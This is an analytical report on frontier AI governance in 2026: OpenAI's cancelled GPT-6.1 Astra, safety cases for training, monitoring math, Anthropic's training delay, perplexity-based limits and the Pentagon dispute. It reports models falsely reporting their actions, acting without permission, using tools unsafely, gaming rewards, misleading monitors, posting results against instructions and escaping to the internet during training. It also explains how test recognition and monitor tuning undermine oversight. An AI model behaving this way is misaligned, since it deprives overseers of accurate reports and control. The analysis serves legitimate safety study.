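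Press accounts are more detailed and more strongly worded. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) quotes The Wall Street Journal, which had interviewed Jain and reported "higher levels of deception" than in GPT-6 Astra. According to the newspaper, the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* (24 часа) reports that it nevertheless did better than earlier models on complex tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the result simply as a failure, including on honesty. Sam Altman, by contrast, presented the decision on television as a normal part of developing products.

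The deception described here is false reporting. This is serious because a person who supervises an agent by reading its reports will approve things that never happened. But it does not show that the model was pursuing a hidden aim, as the word "deception" can suggest.

These accounts describe the shortfall but give no scores, so it is hard to tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set a pass mark beforehand. OpenAI's standard evidently allows some overstepping, because it released GPT-6 Astra even though that model sometimes looked for ways around barriers in tests.

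OpenAI cancelled only this version. It hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model (the model before any reinforcement learning) and use it for later GPT-6 models. That makes sense if the faults came from how OpenAI rewarded the model, but if some were already in the base model, later versions may inherit them. OpenAI also lost less by cancelling because it can reuse the base model and because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. Still, it announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to be without a new model, and gave no new release date.

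### Safety cases before training

On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal covers technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

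Researchers had already suggested using safety cases for training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as development. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments about deployment, and the method is awkward to apply to training. Before an RL run, the resulting system does not exist yet, and the run may change the behaviour that the argument relies on. A safety case for training therefore has to rest heavily on what surrounds the model.

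The guidelines have three aims, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- **Alignment.** The developer should clean its training tasks, with AI agents and with manual checks, so that a model never earns rewards for cheating. It should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. It should also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders, because a model that loses points for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway.
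- **Containment.** The developer should have partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox, the systems behind it and every service the model could reach.
- **Monitoring.** A live monitor should catch nearly all harmful actions, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run. The developer should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

Penalties have to be surprisingly large to work. Suppose that finishing a task earns one point, and that the only way to finish is to go round a barrier. A model that stops and asks for permission earns nothing. If the grader catches a share q of violations and deducts L points for each, a violation earns on average

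(1 − q) − qL

This is negative only if L is greater than (1 − q)/q. The penalty must exceed one point if the grader catches half of all violations, and nine points if it catches a tenth. Very heavy penalties can make a model less likely to attempt difficult tasks. Jain's remark about balancing persistence against unauthorised actions describes this trade-off, which is a reason to spend money on better graders before raising the penalties.

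The monitor has a similar problem with false alarms. Suppose that 10 of the 100,000 tasks in a run include a real attempt to escape, and that the monitor catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless tasks. It will raise about 110 alarms, of which only 10 are real. If every alarm pauses the run, staff will soon want to make the monitor less sensitive. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warned that companies could drift in this way, gradually trimming monitoring rules that have never caught anything real.

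OpenAI wrote the guidelines for RL training only, so they do not cover deployment. In November it described broader rules. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before it goes to outside users. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and it expects the requirements to slow its releases.

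### Who reviews the argument

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, wording that does not require the main internal check to take place. Internal critics have also been leaving. David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, resigned in public protest, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

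On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can see safety-case documents. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mostly for OpenAI's researchers.

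Apollo Research has the task closest to reviewing a complete safety case. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If all four held, OpenAI would have a good argument that its current models are not secretly working against it. Apollo can publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

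Altman had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. These agreements fall well short of that, since they are brief pilots without access to Slack and none of them includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the one it got. The three dismissed researchers argued that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide unwelcome facts.

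OpenAI also faces legal risk. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit gives OpenAI a strong reason to want favourable reports, so outsiders have an equally strong reason to want assessors who can choose what to look at.

### When a model may recognise the test

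Evidence that the model will behave well is the weakest part of a safety case for training. Engineers can check a network barrier by inspecting or attacking it, but developers mostly have to judge a model's behavior by watching it in tests, and models such as GPT-6 Astra often write that they seem to be in a test.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the tests it does not recognise, and in real use, it misbehaves at a rate m. The failure rate that testers see is then

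(1 − r) × m

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on that observed rate is about 3/n. Dividing by 1 − r gives the bound on the rate that matters:

m ≤ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

If a model passes 300 tests without misbehaving and recognises none of them as tests, its misbehaviour rate m is at most about 1%. If it recognises half of them, the bound rises to 2%, which is tolerable. The bound is 10% if it recognises 90% of the tests and about 100% if it recognises 99%, at which point the clean results no longer limit m.

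Testers could make up for recognition by running more tests if they knew the recognition rate r. But they can only estimate r from what the model writes, and the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track recognition and to set levels at which it blocks further progress. This is sensible as long as nobody then trains the model to stop mentioning tests, which would lower the measured rate without reducing recognition.

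The calculation assumes the worst case. A model might recognise every test and behave the same way regardless. It might also behave worse in tests if it reasons that nothing in a simulation matters, which is one possible explanation for the simulated attacks that GPT-6 Astra carried out for the UK AI Security Institute. Test recognition therefore makes results harder to interpret, because they could either understate or overstate how badly the model would behave in real use.

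A model that games its tests would look better than it is, so a bad result is harder to dismiss than a good one. A developer can therefore reasonably cancel a release on weaker evidence than it would need to approve one, which favours OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

More realistic tests help. OpenAI built some of its evaluations from real failures of the long-horizon model, and found that better results on them were associated with safer behaviour in use. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. But the most realistic evidence comes from real work, where the model can do damage. OpenAI deals with this by starting with a small internal group, monitoring the model closely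 and widening access slowly. This is probably the best method available, and it means that internal deployment is part of the testing.

### Keeping a model inside the company

In December Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic considered their companies' unreleased models too powerful to release safely. Yeni Şafak, relaying the report, describes concerns that reinforcement learning can teach advanced models to game their rewards and get around guardrails, and that the most advanced internal systems reportedly give misleading explanations of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. The accounts are anonymous, but the incidents OpenAI has disclosed make the concern about reward-seeking easy to believe.

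Some of the employees think the problems can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models, according to Business Today. A middle option is to keep the strongest models for internal use, or to offer them only through particular products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians.

Keeping a model internal solves some problems, because strangers cannot jailbreak it and the developer can monitor every session and shut them all down together. The company can still benefit from the model. An Anthropic mathematician reportedly used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

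Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and incidents at OpenAI that year support this. One unreleased model posted its results on a public site against instructions, and another reached the internet during training. OpenAI's staff may also connect an internal model to Slack, the company's code and its infrastructure. Internal models receive less outside scrutiny too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to them only "in some cases", and customers and independent researchers cannot report faults in a model they have never used.

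An internal-only rule therefore works well against misuse by outsiders but poorly against misbehaviour by the model, unless the company also restricts what the model can reach. Stopping training would prevent new models from misbehaving, but a company that stops alone may fall behind. OpenAI complained that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage without its knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back releases even at a commercial cost, and it had already announced a delay to its next training run.

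## Anthropic's delayed training run and the limits proposed for building stronger models

Anthropic announced the delay to its next training run on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. The delay affects pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI could cite test results when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic was limiting a model that did not exist yet, and it said no incident had prompted the decision. It based its case on how fast the whole field was moving. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a careful developer should slow down if other companies don't.

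### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic introduced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were and set required protections for each level. If Anthropic lacked adequate protections for a model, the policy required it to pause until it had them. The company also promised to define each level by the time its models reached the one below.

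The promise about definitions was the first to weaken. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections before it had fully defined level 4. It had published capability thresholds for level 4, but not the tests for early warning signs that it had promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

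Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic now need not pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which inform outsiders but do not force the company to stop.

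Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, the new condition would almost never require a pause. In November, Anthropic went further than that condition seems to require.

### What Anthropic held back

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combined a proposal for legislation with an account of what Anthropic had done voluntarily. It had set four limits:

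- It moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller research projects continued.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.
- It postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while testing continued.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic calls the rule an experiment.

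Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause in releases most likely applies to stronger models that were not yet on sale. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* describes the pause as covering "some advanced models" that fell short of the standards Anthropic wanted for more capable systems. A pause limited to stronger models would also explain why Anthropic loosened the filters on Fable 5.2 in the same month. A filter that misses one dangerous request in a hundred may be good enough for one model but too weak for another whose answers could do much more harm.

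Anthropic delayed the training run mainly to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. It was also improving its training data and the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning.

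Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious. But Amodei said it was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry, so a rival that has not run such a search may have a similar number still unfixed.

### How much time six weeks buys

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, so the delay is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

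Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates a far smaller effect on safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is probably this short mainly because research continues during the postponement, so the January run can start with better methods than a November run would have had.

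Both men could be right. Releasing a model six weeks late costs Anthropic sales even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The delay may also have a benefit that a forecast of dates does not capture, because the new weights will be harder to steal if the secure clusters are ready before training starts.

Still, the delay is far shorter than what Amodei said was needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that came before this one, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He had seen little use for a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive and hack, so researchers had something to study. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of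 agents could take over much of the internet if it behaved as badly as the one that attacked Hugging Face but was more capable.

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's main worry is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Anthropic already does a limited form of it. WPXI reported that METR, which reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Full self-improvement would mean a model building its successor, which builds the next one, with no human intervening or understanding the process. Amodei thinks that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

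He wants Congress to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A simplified calculation shows why a fixed wait could matter more as development speeds up. Suppose the next generation of models takes eight months to build, and each generation lets its developer build the following one in half the time. However many generations there are, they all arrive within

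8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 16 months

If each new model must wait three months before it helps build the next one, every gap between models after the first grows by three months, and no gap can shrink below three months. Ten generations then take about 43 months, compared with about 20 months under a 14-day wait.

The real delay would be shorter, because staff and older models can keep working during the wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule throughout, he estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He stresses that these numbers are very uncertain. By these estimates, the 14-day rule would slow dangerous AI more than the widely reported six-week postponement, but even the legal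 version would delay it by much less than a year.

In his estimate for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could make ten modest upgrades and never have to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

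An inspector could check the waiting time using the date training ended and the records of what the model did afterwards. The work that the rule forbids is harder to define, because a program that finds errors in training data could make a model both safer and more capable. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, Anthropic decides whether such a program counts as safety work or capability work.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or deployment when a model reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The difficulty is deciding which abilities count and how much protection is enough. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, because companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's risks against their own profits, but he expects every use of it to be disputed. He prefers to cap the computing power a company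 may use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, although a cap becomes less effective as researchers learn to do more with the same machines.

### Limits based on perplexity

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, would reflect such gains in efficiency. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should agree on limits based partly on this measure.

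A model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over n tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The log-perplexity is 1.04 and the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. The model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If it had always been choosing among ten equally likely tokens, its perplexity would be 10, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) explains. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1.

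Pachocki published log-perplexities measured on OpenAI's internal code. The last two columns below are conversions of those values, assuming he used natural logarithms. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
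| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% |

The differences look small, but they accompanied large changes in what the models could do. To predict the next line of a program well, a model has to work out what the program is for, so better prediction tends to bring broader ability. Perplexity also remains usable after models have mastered the usual benchmarks, and it can give an early warning because a developer can measure it before teaching a model to act as an agent.

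There are good reasons not to rely on a perplexity limit alone. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI's models learned to reason at length in that time. A perplexity limit would have missed most of that progress, and a company nearing the limit could spend more on reinforcement learning instead.

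Companies are also hard to compare, partly because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 200. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while one that splits it into 200 has a log-perplexity of 1.0, even though they predict the passage equally well. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, split into the same tokens. It scored 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, suggested that companies might have to measure prediction per byte of text instead, using a shared dataset.

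Even if perplexity scores were perfectly comparable, they would not show where danger begins. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what will appear near 0.7. Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A perplexity limit is therefore best used as a signal to stop and test thoroughly, alongside direct tests of hacking, biology and agents' behaviour. Pachocki himself proposes combining perplexity with "other measurements".

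OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to stay below each limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's chain of thought. But he did not set a first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that he also did not specify the milestone or who would confirm that a developer had reached it.

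### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted Pachocki's idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, which would rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. They argue that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

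They suggest basing the first threshold mainly on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI could find this hard to meet, since it has said that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but the test could be easy if the companies agree on a low standard.

OpenAI's proposal differs from Amodei's mainly in who sets the limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that OpenAI relies on agreement among laboratories, with no named verifier or penalty, while Amodei wants legal limits. The two proposals could still be compatible, since Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. An agreement could come sooner than a law, and Altman had said in September that companies should not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. But a company could leave an agreement just when keeping to it became expensive.

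### The argument from competition

Neither company proposes to stop. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lawfare quotes an older statement in which Anthropic said it was "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" if powerful AI was coming regardless. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

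1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not a careful company does.
2. If the careful company drops out, less careful developers will lead.
3. A careful company at the front can make the whole field safer.
4. So a careful company should stay at or near the front.

The belief that others will build stronger models anyway can help make itself true, as it can with the publication of open weights. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi criticises Amodei for saying flatly that others will go ahead while ruling out most attempts to stop them. The claim has also become less certain since the September essay, after which the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's proposal.

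The reply is that governments may not agree. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's development. Lifland wants American companies to pause as soon as possible and the United States to seek a deal with China. If China refuses, the companies would resume slowly. Testing whether China would agree would give better evidence than a prediction, but the United States would lose some of its lead.

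The argument that less careful developers would lead if Anthropic stopped is most persuasive if the next company in line is reckless. The lead would probably pass to OpenAI or Google, and OpenAI paused its own training in September and withheld a finished model. If OpenAI took the lead, the world would lose only whatever extra care Anthropic takes compared with OpenAI. Anthropic can reply that even a small difference in care matters when the possible harm is very large, and that not all of its rivals have slowed down. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

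**A careful leader makes the field safer.** Amodei calls the process by which other companies take up a leader's safety practices a "race to the top". He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. There is also public evidence of this effect. Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made the same promise.

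But Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example without leading. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic gets others to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, and considers Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate".

Whether a careful company should stay in front depends on how much its lead lowers the risk of catastrophe and how much the extra speed it causes raises it. If, for illustration, the chance of a catastrophe is 3% when the careful company leads and 5% when a rival does, staying in front is worthwhile only if the extra speed adds less than two percentage points. Nobody knows these numbers, and a company that earns billions from staying in front is badly placed to estimate them impartially.

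The argument justifies keeping a capable, careful developer near the frontier, but not any particular speed, and it is compatible with delays much longer than six weeks. It also doesn't establish when to stop, because a rival might be worse however dangerous the technology becomes. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this.

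### When one firm's rule depends on another's

Safety frameworks now contain the same reasoning. Anthropic's includes the condition about its lead, and OpenAI's allows the company to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

A clause of this kind prevents a company from making a sacrifice that protects nobody. But like DeepSeek's levels, it lets the least careful company lower everyone's standards. Two equally matched companies following a rule like Anthropic's would both continue without adequate safeguards because neither has a significant lead, even if each would gladly stop as long as the other did.

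It would be better for each company to promise to slow down if the others do. That promise works only if each company can see what the others are doing, and OpenAI says it could not when it paused in September. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog, had dismissed an earlier conditional pledge by Anthropic as one "that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. The November delay has no such condition, so it is a stronger commitment than the earlier pledge or the current policy.

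### The fear of regulatory capture

Some critics think the proposed laws would mainly protect the companies asking for them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers favor incumbents, which have many lawyers and would help write the rules, then use them to shut out competitors. He also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

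His worry about officials is reasonable, given that the government took Anthropic's models offline in June without publishing its evidence. Anthropic asked at the time for a defined process, and Amodei's plan includes one. This would make arbitrary orders easier to challenge, but it would not guarantee that officials judge well.

Parts of Amodei's plan fit poorly with the charge that it protects incumbents. An incumbent trying to protect itself would usually want one weak federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and he says complying with the law should not protect a company from liability. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal is more open to this criticism. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal gave far more detail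 on overriding state law than on thresholds, measurements or assessors.

A small developer could still suffer if it approached the frontier and had to pay for audits designed for a much larger company. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, would require each developer to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one.

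### What outsiders can verify

The Tech Trenches post asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened, since the public never saw the November start date and will not see the January one. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, provides some independent evidence, because it disclosed a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Even so, Anthropic alone decides when it is "satisfied" enough to start. Investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as expensive, since the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

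Embedded evaluators could answer many of these questions. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that, under the September plan, they would have desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

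With that access, an evaluator could find the original start date in planning documents and confirm from computing records that pretraining had not begun. Such records would also show whether anyone used a new model for forbidden research during its 14 days. An evaluator could also read the release standard and see whether managers lowered it when a launch was due. But the evaluator could not order Anthropic to wait longer, and would still have to judge for itself whether the standard was high enough.

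As with OpenAI's pilot agreements, the access so far is narrower than planned, largely because the laboratories want to protect intellectual property, according to thezvi. Even limited access can produce an important and uncomfortable finding, such as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving. But relying so heavily on one organisation is a weakness, and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to "METR's monopoly on trust". A second evaluator with the same access could catch METR's mistakes and would make it harder for a company to replace a critic with a friendlier assessor.

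The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, extends the idea of outside scrutiny across the industry. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether a company has the controls it claims and whether staff follow them, including a 14-day wait if the company had adopted one. Because the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, the auditor could report that a company had ignored its own waiting period but could not stop the next training run.

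## Anthropic and the Pentagon: refusing fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance

In its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, Anthropic limited how the department could use models it already had, rather than holding back a new model as it did with the delayed training run. The department could use Claude for most military work, but not for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

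American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one, and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions and kept two, according to the agreed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's AI contracts.

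### From contract talks to a blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei refused two days later. He pointed out that by making both threats, Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

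On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth declared that no company working for the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. The law at issue in California covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the government had illegally punished it for its public criticism. She cited, among other evidence, an email in which Under Secretary Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, told Amodei the day after the formal designation, "I think we are very close here." She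 also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product, and doesn't mention an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is deliberate manipulation, even if done with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about the limits it enforces does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply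 chain risk*.

The majority's reading is very broad. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018. There was no reported decision by early December.

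For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to other agencies and to contractors' unrelated businesses. Michael said on television on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Autonomous weapons: not reliable enough yet

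Anthropic had separate reasons for the two restrictions, and only one of them depends on how well Claude works.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and attacking targets. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and he thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that frontier models were not reliable enough to power them, and that the guardrails needed to replace a trained soldier's judgment did not exist. He had offered to help the department improve reliability, but it had not accepted.

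This restriction could therefore end once someone shows that the models are reliable and builds the missing oversight. But the statement doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so nobody outside the talks can tell how close the restriction is to ending.

A single accuracy score would not settle the question, because the same weapon can be far more dangerous in one place than in another. Let b be the share of objects in an area that are military, d the chance that the weapon recognises a military object, and f the chance that it mistakes a civilian object for a military one. If it attacks everything it classes as military, the share of its attacks that hit civilian objects is

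f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + db)

Suppose d is 99% and f is 1%. In waters where 90% of the vessels are warships, about 0.1% of the attacks would hit civilian vessels. In a city where 1% of the vehicles are military, the same software, with the same test scores, would hit civilian vehicles in half of its attacks.

Evidence that a fully autonomous weapon is reliable has to come from the setting in which the military would use it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 is wrong, testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials there without an error. The trials would have to include people trying to surrender, as well as the jamming and decoys an enemy would use to fool the system. Testers would also need to check whether errors come in clusters, because a thousand drones running the same model could all make the same mistake within an hour.

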